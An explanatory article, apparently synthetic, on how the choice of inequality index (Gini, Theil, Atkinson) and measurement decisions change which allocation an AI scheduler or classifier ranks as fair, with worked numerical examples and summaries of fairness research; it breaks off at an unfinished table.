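# How the choice of inequality index changes which AI decision counts as aligned

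## What an inequality index does inside an AI objective

An inequality index is a number that measures how unequally a group of people share something, with 0 for perfect equality. Economists and statisticians devised the best-known ones, the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices, mainly to compare incomes. Developers now use the same formulas in AI systems that divide things among people, such as earnings among taxi drivers, computing time among network users, or phone calls among patients. Two formulas can rank the same options differently, and then the choice of formula determines what the system ought to do.

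In this example, a clinic uses an AI scheduler to divide its outreach work among five neighbourhoods of equal size. The scheduler can follow one of five policies. Each policy gives every neighbourhood an amount of benefit, on a scale where 0 means none and 10 means twice as much as 5. The table lists each policy's amounts from smallest to largest.

| Policy | Benefit to each neighbourhood | Total |
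|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 12, 16, 28 | 70 |
| B | 3, 11, 12, 12, 12 | 50 |
| C | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 50 |
| D | 8, 8, 8, 8, 18 | 50 |
| E | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 |

Each of the five policies ranks first by some reasonable measure. A has the largest total. E is the only perfectly equal policy, so any inequality index used alone ranks it first. D gives its worst-off neighbourhood more than any other policy gives its own. B, C and D have the same total, and among these three the Gini index ranks B first while the Theil index ranks C first.

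ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit for maternal and child health, uses a scheduler much like this one. It sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, roughly 22 per cent of whom drop out within three months, and its health workers can phone only a fixed number each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, an AI system that began choosing whom to phone in April 2022 and has reached more than 350,000 mothers. The system earns a reward of 1 for each week in which a mother listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and it is designed to maximise the total over time. In a trial with 3,000 mothers per group, the better of two versions cut the fall in listening by 31 per cent compared with a group that got no calls from health workers. This is a success by the standard that ranks policy A first, but the figure doesn't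 show which mothers gained.

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) considered a similar problem, a diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors for everyone. It replaced the total outcome with two alternative objectives: the outcome of the worst-off group, and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' outcomes together. Across three test domains, the new allocations were three to five times more balanced between groups, with little loss in the total.

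### Policies, profiles and two kinds of score

A policy is one way the AI system could act, and what matters here is the benefit it gives each person or group. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the term is more specific. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state of the system. Following such a rule gives each participant an expected total reward, and Tu and colleagues judge fairness on the list of those totals. A list like this, with one number for each person or group, is called a benefit profile. For example, the profile of policy C is (5, 8, 10, 12, 15).

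An inequality index turns a profile into one number that reflects how uneven the profile is, but not how large its total is. E scores 0, and so would a policy that gave every neighbourhood 70 or one that gave every neighbourhood 1.

A welfare function scores how well everyone is doing as a group, counting both the overall level of welfare and its distribution. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ is how well person i is doing. Person i's welfare weight is the amount by which F rises when Vᵢ rises slightly. A plain sum gives everyone the same weight, while an egalitarian function gives more weight to people who are worse off.

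The difference matters when an AI system maximises a fairness measure. Tu and colleagues require that such a measure never fall when some participants gain and none lose. The negative of the Gini index fails this requirement, because raising the best-off neighbourhood in D from 18 to 20 increases inequality even though no neighbourhood loses anything. A scheduler whose only goal is low inequality would choose E over D, leaving all five neighbourhoods with less.

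Most indices in serious use obey the transfer principle, under which moving benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, reduces inequality. The British economist Hugh Dalton made it a test of inequality measures in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). In policy C, shifting 2 units from the top neighbourhood to the bottom one gives (7, 8, 10, 12, 13), which is more equal by every index that obeys the principle. The reduction in inequality is greatest when the transfer equals half the gap, which here would leave both neighbourhoods with 10.

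Not everyone accepts the principle in every case. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) gives the example of a transfer from the richest person to the next richest. This leaves the top two further from everybody else taken together, and some people would not call that equalising. The principle also does not rank many pairs of profiles. No series of the transfers it covers leads from any one of B, C and D to another, so indices that all obey the principle can still rank the three differently.

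### Four places where an index enters

An inequality index enters most directly through the training objective, the quantity that a system learns to maximise. Tu and colleagues replace the usual sum of rewards with a welfare function, and one of their two examples is the generalized Gini function. It sorts the benefits from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that never increase from one benefit to the next, and adds up the results. Equal weights give the average, while putting all the weight on the lowest benefit gives maximin, which ranks policies by how well the worst-off person does. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same function and notes that a policy optimised for the plain sum generally fails to maximise it, so a developer cannot rely on maximising total reward to produce fairness.

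Other families of welfare functions also range from egalitarian to utilitarian. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) offers three. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies one such family to generative AI tools and studies how the best policy for responding to users or querying them first changes with a single inequality-aversion parameter. At 0, the welfare function is total utility. At 1, it is the product of utilities, and at infinity, it is the utility of the worst-off user.

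The choice of index makes no difference when participants are interchangeable. Tu and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy is best under every fairness measure in their class if it treats participants alike and, among such policies, maximises the sum of the platform's reward and the average participant's reward. The result does not cover neighbourhoods with different needs, because they are not interchangeable.

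An index can also serve as a penalty or a constraint on another goal. With a penalty, the system maximises the total benefit minus some multiple of the index, and the multiple sets how much benefit the system will give up for a given fall in inequality. With a constraint, the developer sets a maximum value for the index. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) uses a constraint in a decentralised computing network, requiring the Gini coefficient of the reward rates to stay below a fixed maximum so that a few users don't monopolise the supply.

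Suppose the clinic maximises total benefit under a Gini ceiling. If the ceiling is loose enough to allow A, the clinic chooses A. If the ceiling is 0, only E is allowed. A ceiling that excludes only A leaves B, C and D tied for the highest total, so the scheduler needs another rule to choose between them. The choice of index also matters, because a tightening Gini ceiling excludes C before B, while a tightening Theil ceiling excludes B first.

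An inequality index used as an evaluation metric scores decisions after they are made. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models assign tasks, round by round, to twelve smaller models that represented a community of workers. They treated the number of tasks each worker received as its welfare and reported 1 minus the Gini coefficient as the allocator's fairness. Used this way, the index affects which allocations look acceptable to readers of the results, but not the allocations themselves.

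A benchmark score ranks the systems themselves. Shi and colleagues multiplied their fairness figure by return on investment (successful tasks relative to cost). Of the 20 models they tested, DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first on the product. Kimi-K2 would have come first on fairness alone, and Hunyuan-TurboS on return on investment alone. Developers who tune their next model to score higher on such a benchmark make its formula part of the training objective, whether or not they discussed it.

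### What counts as aligned

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. For a system that distributes benefits, a policy counts as aligned when it ranks highest by the distributive standard that the system ought to serve. This narrow definition leaves out honesty, obedience and much else. Changing the standard can therefore change which policy is aligned, even if the options and data stay the same. Making a scheduler carry out its objective flawlessly does not settle whether it should choose A or D.

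Instructing the scheduler to be fair would not tell it which of the five policies to choose, because each can be called fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single notion of fairness is universally accepted, and tests how language models apply the idea. The study put each model in the place of one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and asked about its share, using the same questions that 150 people had answered. The models' answers matched those of their human counterparts between 55 and 67 per cent of the time.

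The wording of the question shaped the standard the models applied. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models that could see everyone's bundle. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models reasoned about whether they had a quarter of the total value, or whether they would envy another pirate. When asked whether they wanted to keep their bundle or swap it, they mostly reasoned about their own payoff. But when an allocation gave nobody cause for envy, they reasoned about envy under either wording.

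The pirates were judging their own shares of indivisible goods, so this is only indirect evidence about a scheduler that divides outreach among other people. The task-allocation experiment by Shi and colleagues is closer to the scheduler's situation. They found that most models tended to favour productivity despite the severe inequality that resulted, and that threats or temptations in the prompt could push them towards more equal divisions. If "fair" is left undefined, the standard applied depends on the model's habits and on whoever words the prompt.

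Training on examples of good conduct does not avoid the choice either. As Gabriel argues, someone must still decide whose conduct to learn from and which data to leave out. Kasy argues that the people affected by AI systems should have a say in the objective, because these systems maximise one measurable objective in a world where people's interests conflict, and so nearly always produce winners and losers.

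### From Gini to Atkinson

Choosing an index would be easier if one of them were simply the correct, neutral measurement. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini hoped for something like this. In the 1890s Vilfredo Pareto had measured inequality by the exponent of a law that incomes supposedly follow, so his measure was meaningless wherever the law failed. Gini's coefficient of 1914 needed no such law. It is half the average gap between all pairs of incomes, divided by the mean, and Gini meant it to apply to very different kinds of variables. *Gini vs. Dalton* (Brandolini, 2015) quotes a later remark in which Gini extends such methods even to anatomical characteristics.

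Dalton thought this was the wrong model for economics. An economist should care about uneven incomes because they reduce welfare, just as a farmer cares about uneven rainfall because it reduces the crop. Dalton therefore defined inequality as the welfare that an equal division of the same income would produce, divided by the welfare that the actual division produces. Calculating this ratio requires an assumption about how welfare depends on income. Dalton tried two, that welfare grows with the logarithm of income and that it levels off towards a limit, and got two different measures. Dalton concluded that no single measure could be appropriate for every possible relation between income and welfare.

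Since nobody knew the true relation, Dalton used general tests, chiefly the transfer principle. The mean deviation, a common statistic of the time, did badly because it does not change when a government taxes people just below the average income to pay pensions to the poor. Gini's mean difference and the standard deviation both passed. Dalton advised looking for corroboration from several measures instead of trusting one.

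Gini replied in 1921 that the Italian methods were meant to estimate the inequality of incomes and wealth, not of welfare. His objection had some merit, because Dalton's approach needed a link between income and welfare that no one could observe, and assumed the link was the same for everybody.

In *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), the British economist Anthony Atkinson avoided the difficulty by defining social welfare directly on incomes instead of as a sum of individual utilities. Social welfare then represents the view of someone judging the whole distribution. That judge can name an equally distributed equivalent, which is the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. If a judge considers policy C, with its average of 10, exactly as good as 9 for everyone, inequality is 1 − 9/10, or 10 per cent. A parameter, now usually written ε, sets how averse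 to inequality the judge is. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but Atkinson learned this only after his paper was accepted.

Atkinson argued more broadly that any measure of income inequality rests on "some concept of social welfare" (quoted from his paper in Aaberge, Bourguignon et al., 2017, *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*). Anyone who chooses an index therefore chooses such a concept, knowingly or not. Creedy recounts that in Atkinson's own data, the ranking of countries by inequality varied substantially as ε rose.

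John Weymark in 1981 and Menahem Yaari in 1987 showed that the Gini coefficient also has a welfare function behind it, one that weights each income by its rank and gives the lowest the most weight. Brandolini still sees a use for Gini's descriptive approach, because it captures real differences between people that an extreme ethical index might miss, but holds that description and value judgement cannot be separated in this field. The value judgement in the Gini coefficient is that an income's weight should depend only on its rank. The worst-off neighbourhood under policy B has a benefit of 3, and it would get the same weight with a benefit of 7 if it still ranked last. Tu and colleagues use the generalized Gini function from Weymark's paper as a training objective, and it also weights by rank.

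## Deciding what is distributed, among whom, and when it is measured

The numbers in a benefit profile depend on earlier decisions, which can change the best policy as easily as the choice of index can. Before computing anything, a developer should state what the benefit is, what counts as zero, which people or groups are included, what period is covered, and whether the benefit is measured before or after the outcomes of chance are known. For ARMMAN's phone calls, the benefit might be the number of weeks in which a mother actually listens to a message, counted from zero, for every enrolled mother over one year. The developer should base each of these choices on the system's purpose and fix the wording before anyone sees which policy it favours.

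### The zero point

Most inequality indices are relative, meaning that they depend only on ratios between benefits. Multiplying every benefit by 60 to convert hours to minutes leaves these indices unchanged, but adding the same amount to every benefit changes them. If each neighbourhood in policy B gets 10 more, the profile becomes (13, 21, 22, 22, 22). The gaps stay the same but the average doubles, so the Gini index falls by half, from 0.152 to 0.076. The absolute Gini, which is the ordinary Gini multiplied by the average, stays at 1.52.

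A developer can add such a constant without noticing. A satisfaction survey scored from 1 to 5 gives a lower Gini than the same answers scored from 0 to 4. Adding a constant can also change which policy ranks as more equal. The Theil index is 0.069 for D and 0.080 for B, so D ranks as more equal. After adding 10 to every benefit in both policies, the index is 0.018 for D and 0.017 for B, so B ranks as more equal.

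Welfare functions have the same weakness. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) scores decisions by alpha fairness, a family of welfare functions equivalent to Atkinson's. The family requires positive numbers, and the paper suggests shifting the utility scale upwards if necessary. This shift can change which policy ranks first. At an inequality aversion of 3, policy D ranks first among the five, with an equally distributed equivalent of 8.7 against 7.7 for A. After a shift of 10, A ranks first, by 20.5 to 19.2. The shift reduces the ratio between the best-off and worst-off neighbourhoods in A from seven to less than three.

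Zero should mean that a person gets none of the benefit. A quick test is whether "twice as much" makes sense. Hours of care and sums of money pass this test, but a survey score usually doesn't. A change since last year also fails because it can be negative. Negative numbers and zeros cause different problems in different indices.

| Index | If someone has 0 | If someone has less than 0 |
|---|---|---|
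| Gini | Works | Can exceed 1; fails if the average is 0 |
| Theil | Works, by a standard convention | No usable value |
| Mean log deviation | Infinite | No usable value |
| Atkinson, ε below 1 | Works | No usable value |
| Atkinson, ε of 1 or more | Always 1 | No usable value |
| Absolute Gini | Works | Works |

Subtracting 9 from every benefit in B, for example, leaves an average of 1 and a Gini of 1.52. The Atkinson entry for zeros matters more in practice. At ε = 1 or above, a policy that leaves one neighbourhood with nothing scores the same as one that leaves four with nothing.

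### Relative and absolute inequality

Whether to measure inequality by the ratios or the gaps between incomes is also an ethical question. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist". His "centrist" measures lie between the two, rising when all incomes grow in the same proportion and falling when everyone gets the same extra amount. According to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, most researchers seem to hold the relative view.

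The economist Joshua Greenstein, writing on the blog Developing Economics, gives the example of two people with incomes of $10 and $100 that both rise by 20 per cent. Relative inequality stays the same, but the gap grows from $90 to $108. The clinic would have to choose between relative and absolute measures if its budget grew enough to multiply every benefit in policy B by 1.5. B's Gini would still be 0.152, better than policy C's 0.192, but its absolute Gini would be 2.28, worse than C's 1.92.

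The choice can reverse a trend as well as a ranking. Greenstein recalculated inequality between countries with a centrist measure, the Krtscha index, and found that it rose from the 1960s through the 1990s, whereas the Gini had shown a decline. But absolute measures also give some results that few people would agree with. Greenstein cites the economist S. Subramanian, who points out that they assign the same inequality to a society where one person has nothing and another has $1 million as to one where the two have $1 million and $2 million.

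For an AI system, an absolute measure removes the problem of the zero point, but its value depends on the units. The absolute Gini is 60 times larger in minutes than in hours, so a developer who uses it as a penalty must rescale the penalty's weight when the units change. Atkinson's approach also works with the absolute view. *Measuring Economic Inequalities* derives a family of welfare-based indices for each view, the Atkinson–Kolm–Sen family for relative inequality and the Kolm–Pollak family for absolute inequality.

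### What the benefit is

A scheduler can measure the resources it hands out, the outcomes they produce, or the well-being of the people who receive them. Suppose a nurse has 12 hours for two neighbourhoods, and an hour produces 1 unit of health in the first and 2 in the second. Giving each neighbourhood 6 hours divides the time equally but produces unequal health gains of 6 and 12. To produce equal gains of 8, the nurse must spend 8 hours in the first and 4 in the second.

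Resources are the easiest to measure and the most fully under the system's control, but they ignore differences in need. Outcomes are closer to what the programme is for, but they also depend on much that the scheduler cannot change. Well-being is arguably what matters in the end, but it has no agreed zero, and every way of comparing it between people is disputed. A reasonable rule is to move from resources towards well-being as far as the measurements allow, and to state which of the three was used.

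In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) chose to measure what Twitter authors received in likes and retweets rather than views, partly because views were not public. They also reasoned that a platform could even out views artificially by showing users more low-quality posts from under-represented groups, whereas a like reflects somebody's judgement of the post.

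The developer must also decide whether to measure what the system adds or what people end up with. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* separates these by assigning each person a baseline utility and a further benefit if selected. Suppose two people start with 10 and 2, and the system has 4 units to give. Giving each person 2 units makes the gains equal and leaves them with 12 and 4. Giving all 4 to the second person leaves them with 10 and 6. The first division is more equal if the index measures gains, and the second is more equal if it measures final levels.

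### How machine learning turned errors into benefits

Much of the machine-learning work on inequality indices concerns classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) wanted to determine which of two unfair classifiers was more unfair. They defined a person's benefit as the prediction minus the true label, plus 1 to avoid negative numbers, where 1 is the favourable label. Someone who gets the loan but would not repay it has a benefit of 2, someone judged correctly has 1, and someone wrongly refused has 0. They measured the inequality of these benefits with generalized entropy, a family of indices that includes the Theil index, and mostly used the member equal to half the squared coefficient of variation. In their example with ten people, a classifier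 with two errors of each kind scored 0.2, and one with three of each kind scored 0.3.

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) let the value of a decision vary with the true label. In their classification experiment, an undeserved favourable decision was worth 1.5 rather than 2. This change can reverse which of two classifiers counts as more equal. Suppose one classifier wrongly approves three applicants out of ten and another wrongly refuses one out of ten. If a wrong approval is worth 2, the second classifier is more equal, scoring 0.056 against 0.062 on the index that Speicher and colleagues used. If it is worth 1.5, the first is more equal, scoring 0.020 against 0.056.

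Speicher and colleagues also proved that the classifier with the least inequality can be extremely inaccurate. Suppose the system can't tell ten applicants apart, and two of them deserve a loan. Refusing them all is right in eight cases and gives an inequality score of 0.125, while approving them all is right in only two and gives 0.025. Switching from refusal to approval adds 1 to everyone's benefit, turning two 0s and eight 1s into two 1s and eight 2s. The score improves only because the index is relative, and an absolute index would rate the two classifiers as equally unequal.

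In *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) turned the measure into a constraint on training. They defined benefit as a × (prediction − label) + c, which makes the arbitrary constants explicit. In their experiments, they kept a at 5 and raised c from 8 to 10, and the index fell. With a = 5 and c = 10, the classifier that scored 0.2 above would score 0.05 for the same errors. They recommend a fairly high ratio of c to a because it makes the index on a sample a better estimate of its true value, but they warn that too high a ratio makes unfairness hard to detect. A regulator's ceiling on the index would therefore set no real limit unless a and c were also fixed.

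Later papers used the 2018 formula anyway. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses it unchanged with the Theil index. *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (2024) reports both the Theil and generalized entropy indices from AIF360, a software library of fairness metrics. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the member of the generalized entropy family that Speicher and colleagues preferred. The formula is practical because it needs only predictions and true labels, but it assumes that the recorded label is what the person deserved. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which the three papers from 2018 and 2023 all use, Jin and colleagues describe the label as whether police arrested someone again within two years, and an arrest does not prove that the person committed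 a crime.

Other researchers measure the consequences of decisions instead of errors. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that plain accuracy is a welfare function in which everybody gains the same from a correct prediction. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, drop that assumption and let people report how much a correct prediction is worth to them. Since people could gain by exaggerating, the learning algorithm includes an auction designed to make honest reports the best strategy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives each of the four combinations of decision and true outcome its own utility, positive for benefits and negative for harms, and compares average utility across groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) also argues for judging fairness by the utility people realise instead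 of by equal error rates. These definitions are better suited to a system that distributes something of value, but negative utilities cannot be used directly in a Theil or Atkinson index.

### Individuals, groups and people left out

Comparing group averages instead of individuals can reverse a choice. Suppose that in policy C the neighbourhoods with 5 and 15 make up the north of the city, and those with 8, 10 and 12 make up the south. Both districts average 10. In policy D, one district averages 8 wherever the boundary is drawn. Maximin selects C when applied to districts, but D when applied to neighbourhoods, because the lowest neighbourhood has 8 in D and 5 in C.

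The Theil index can cover both levels because it divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose C is split into two districts, (5, 8) and (10, 12, 15). Replacing each neighbourhood's benefit with its district's average, 6.5 or 12.33, and computing the index gives the part between groups, 0.043. The part within groups is the sum of the districts' own Theil indices, each weighted by the district's share of the total benefit, which is 0.26 × 0.027 + 0.74 × 0.014 = 0.017. Together the two parts make up C's full 0.060. If C is split into the north and south of the previous paragraph instead, the entire 0.060 lies within the groups.

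The Gini index does not split so cleanly into parts between and within groups. It weights people by their rank in the whole population, and when groups overlap, people's ranks within their groups don't determine that overall rank. For north and south, the part between groups is 0. The districts' own Ginis, each weighted by the district's shares of people and benefit, add up to 0.072. The remaining 0.120 of C's Gini belongs to neither part. Such a remainder is zero only when the groups don't overlap, as with (5, 8) and (10, 12, 15).

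Reducing inequality between groups can increase inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues found that inequality between groups was a tiny fraction of the total. For one classifier on the COMPAS data, it never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6. When they used an existing method to bring the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants closer together, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily as the constraint tightened, and at some settings total inequality rose too. Limiting total inequality does not reliably reduce inequality between groups either. When Jin and colleagues loosened their limit on total inequality, inequality between groups grew on the COMPAS data but shrank on a set of income data.

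Group and individual measures of inequality can't replace each other, so a developer should choose the one that matches the complaint they need to address. Anti-discrimination law is usually about groups, and Speicher and colleagues accept that there may be legal reasons to consider only groups. But a mother who gets no calls has a complaint regardless of her district's average. When both levels matter, the developer should report both the between-group and within-group parts of the Theil index.

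Developers often have no data on group membership. Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the Gini index, which needs none, could substitute for measures that compare groups. They took 269 million tweets from 2021 by 174,600 users whom an earlier project had matched to US voter records. For each day they computed the Gini index of likes and retweets, the top 1 per cent's share of them, and the differences between demographic groups' averages. The measures tended to rise and fall together. Rank correlations with the average difference between groups reached 0.61 for single attributes such as age, and 0.78 for pairs of attributes such as race and gender. Correlations were weaker for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, and for political affiliation alone they were low and not statistically significant.

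Ghosh and colleagues recommend the Gini as a possible proxy for average differences between groups, but show why it can fail. In an example with six people, swapping the shares of two people from different groups removes the difference between the groups but leaves the Gini at 0.25. Transfers within the groups lower the Gini to 0.21 without changing the difference between them. The Twitter data show only how the measures changed from day to day. Nobody changed the platform to reduce the Gini and then measured the difference between groups, so the title's claim that reducing inequality can improve group fairness goes slightly beyond the evidence.

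Which people are counted matters as much as how they are grouped. The Twitter study counted only authors who had tweeted in every month of the year, which excludes those who gave up, perhaps because nobody responded. Policy E has a Gini of 0 among its five neighbourhoods, but if the city has a sixth that the clinic never visits, including it raises the Gini to 0.167. It is safest to count everyone the system could have served, including those who got nothing.

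### Expected and realised benefits

Two people have 2 units each. An AI system can toss a coin and give the winner 10 more, or it can raise both of them to 6 for certain. Before the toss, each person can expect 7, the average of 12 and 2. The toss is therefore better when measured by expected benefits, and no degree of inequality aversion changes this, because both people have the same expectation. After the toss, one person has 12 and the other has 2. With inequality aversion of ε = 2, that is as good as both having 3.43, so the certain 6 is better when measured by realised benefits.

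The case for measuring expected benefits is that the toss gives both people better expected outcomes. If both prefer the toss, a system that refuses it for the sake of fairness overrides the people it is meant to treat fairly. Expected benefits also explain why lotteries seem fair. If a clinic has one blood-sugar monitor and two equally needy patients, tossing a coin seems better than always choosing the first, even though the realised benefits are just as unequal either way. *When to Ask a Question* judges AI tools by realised welfare and proves that randomising then has no value, because some fixed response always does at least as well.

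However, the person who ends up with 2 has to live on 2, and having had a fair chance of 12 does not help. Whether both people would choose the toss also depends on what the numbers measure. If they are amounts of money or care, a cautious person may prefer a certain 6 to an even chance of 12 or 2. If they already measure how much each person values the prospects, including the risks, the argument that both would prefer the toss is much stronger.

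Heidari and colleagues connect the two kinds of caution by asking which model a risk-averse person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, knowing that they will be one of the people affected but not which one. Inequality then becomes a risk to that person, and the measure is applied to realised benefits. One drawback is that the veil treats one person's gamble the same as a gap between two people. The approach also conflicts with some common fairness measures. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), which compares groups by the gap in their utilities, cites an argument by Liang and Lu that such comparisons are incompatible with welfare judgements made behind the veil.

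If two people toss a coin for a small prize a hundred times, each wins about half the prizes, so their realised benefits end up close to their expected ones. Expected benefits are therefore a reasonable standard for a scheduler that makes many small, independent decisions about the same people. For a single large decision, such as a transplant or a prison sentence, the developer should at least report the realised distribution.

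Researchers can also mix the two by accident. Tu and colleagues apply their welfare functions to expected totals, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is the correct order. However, the paper trains its system by rewarding each step for the welfare it adds. Those rewards add up to the welfare of the realised totals, averaged over chance, which the paper treats as equivalent to the welfare of expected totals. The two can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a generalized Gini function gives the lower benefit a weight of two thirds and the higher one a third. The coin toss scores 7 on expected benefits but 5.33 on realised ones, so it beats the certain 6 only when the function is applied to expected benefits.

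Measured inequality also depends on the period of measurement. If a nurse visits two neighbourhoods in alternate weeks, giving 10 units of care to one and none to the other, the Gini is 0.5 every week and 0 over any two consecutive weeks. A long period suits benefits that people can save or wait for. It does not suit food or urgent care, because getting more next week does not make up for going without now. A long period also requires the system to keep a running total for each person. In an example from *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, two people have received 10 and 2 units so far, and the system can give 1 more unit to either. The generalized Gini function is higher if the second person gets it, but had the totals been 2 and 10, it would have been higher if the first person did. A scheduler that uses only today's situation cannot distinguish these cases.

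## Computing the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices and seeing what each favours

Policies B, C and D are useful for comparing the indices because each gives the five neighbourhoods a total benefit of 50, so any difference in the policies' scores comes from the distribution alone. Choosing between policies with different totals also requires a welfare function. In the formulas below, n is the number of neighbourhoods, xᵢ is the benefit to neighbourhood i, and μ is the average benefit, which is 10 for all three policies.

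### The Gini index

The Gini index is half the average gap between two neighbourhoods, expressed as a fraction of the average benefit:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The double sum counts every gap twice, once from each side, and the 2 in the denominator cancels this. Computing the index by hand therefore means adding up the gaps between the ten different pairs and dividing by n²μ, which is 250 here.

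- In B, the lowest neighbourhood is 8 below the next and 9 below each of the other three, and the second lowest is 1 below each of the top three. The gaps add up to 38, so G = 38/250 = 0.152.
- In D, only the top neighbourhood differs from the rest. Four gaps of 10 make 40, so G = 0.160.
- In C, no two neighbourhoods are equal. The ten gaps range from 2 to 10 and add up to 48, so G = 0.192.

An equivalent formula sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and weights them by rank:

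G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n²μ)

With five neighbourhoods the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For C the sum is −20 − 16 + 0 + 24 + 60 = 48, as before.

Some papers divide by n(n − 1) instead of n². Gastwirth's *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes* does so to leave out comparisons of an observation with itself. Dividing by n(n − 1) raises all three values by a quarter, to 0.190 for B, 0.200 for D and 0.240 for C. The order stays the same, but a Gini ceiling of 0.18 would allow B with n² and forbid it with n(n − 1). The difference shrinks as n grows.

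### The Theil index

To compute the Theil index, divide each benefit by the average, multiply the resulting ratio by its own natural logarithm, and average the results:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ)

Neighbourhoods below the average contribute negative terms and those above it contribute positive ones. The positive terms outweigh the negative ones unless every neighbourhood has the same amount.

- In C, the ratios are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The terms are −0.347, −0.179, 0, 0.219 and 0.608, which add up to 0.302, so T = 0.060.
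- In D, four terms of −0.179 and one of 1.058 add up to 0.344, so T = 0.069.
- In B, the terms are −0.361, 0.105 and three of 0.219. They add up to 0.400, so T = 0.080.

The order is C, D, B, the exact reverse of the Gini's.

The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil took the formula from information theory in 1967. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it was arbitrary and made little intuitive sense. Kanbur (2024) answers this objection with a guessing game. Suppose someone picks a dollar at random from a society's total income, and a player must find out whose it is by asking yes-or-no questions. The more equal the incomes, the harder the task. For the clinic's 50 units, the player needs at least 2.32 questions on average if all five neighbourhoods have equal amounts, and at least 2.21 under policy B. The Theil index for policy B is the difference between these two numbers, converted to another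 unit of measurement.

Kanbur also interprets the index as a statistical test of the hypothesis of fairness, and as a measure of how hard it is to reach John Rawls's original position behind the veil of ignorance. These interpretations explain what the index measures, but they give a clinic less reason to minimise it, because nobody benefits from being hard to guess.

### The Atkinson index

The Atkinson index is the fraction by which the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) falls short of the average benefit:

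EDE = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

A = 1 − EDE/μ

Machine-learning papers usually call the first expression a power mean with exponent p = 1 − ε. At ε = 1 the exponent 1/(1 − ε) is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces the formula.

At ε = 2, the EDE is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the benefits.

- In D, the reciprocals are four of 1/8 and one of 1/18, which add up to 0.556. The EDE is 5/0.556 = 9.0, so A = 0.100.
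- In C, they add up to 0.575. The EDE is 8.70, so A = 0.130.
- In B, they add up to 0.674, and about half of that comes from the lowest neighbourhood's 1/3. The EDE is 7.42, so A = 0.258.

A judge with this degree of inequality aversion would consider D's total of 50 just as good as a total of 45 divided equally, and B just as good as a total of about 37 divided equally.

At ε = 0.5, the EDE is the square of the average square root. It is 9.69 for C and 9.68 for D, so the index slightly favours C, at 0.031 against 0.032 for D.

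| Index | B | C | D | Most to least equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.160 | B, D, C |
| Theil | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.069 | C, D, B |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.032 | C, D, B |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.106 | 0.064 | 0.059 | D, C, B |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.258 | 0.130 | 0.100 | D, C, B |

Each of the three policies is the most equal by at least one of these measures. The numbers are comparable only within a row, so Policy B's 0.258 in the last row doesn't mean that it is more unequal than its Gini of 0.152 suggests.

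Changing ε can reorder real distributions too. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, computed the Atkinson index for twelve countries from income data of around 1950. The poorest fifth of the population received 7.8 per cent of income in India and 4.8 per cent in the United States, but the richest twentieth received 33.5 per cent in India and 20.4 per cent in the United States. The United States was more equal at ε = 0.5, with an index of 0.130 against India's 0.188, but India was more equal at ε = 2, with 0.397 against 0.420 for the United States.

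### How each index responds to a small transfer

All three indices satisfy the transfer principle, but they differ in how much a given transfer reduces measured inequality. Suppose a small amount δ goes from neighbourhood j to a worse-off neighbourhood i, where neighbourhoods are ranked from lowest to highest.

| Index | Fall in the index | What matters |
|---|---|---|
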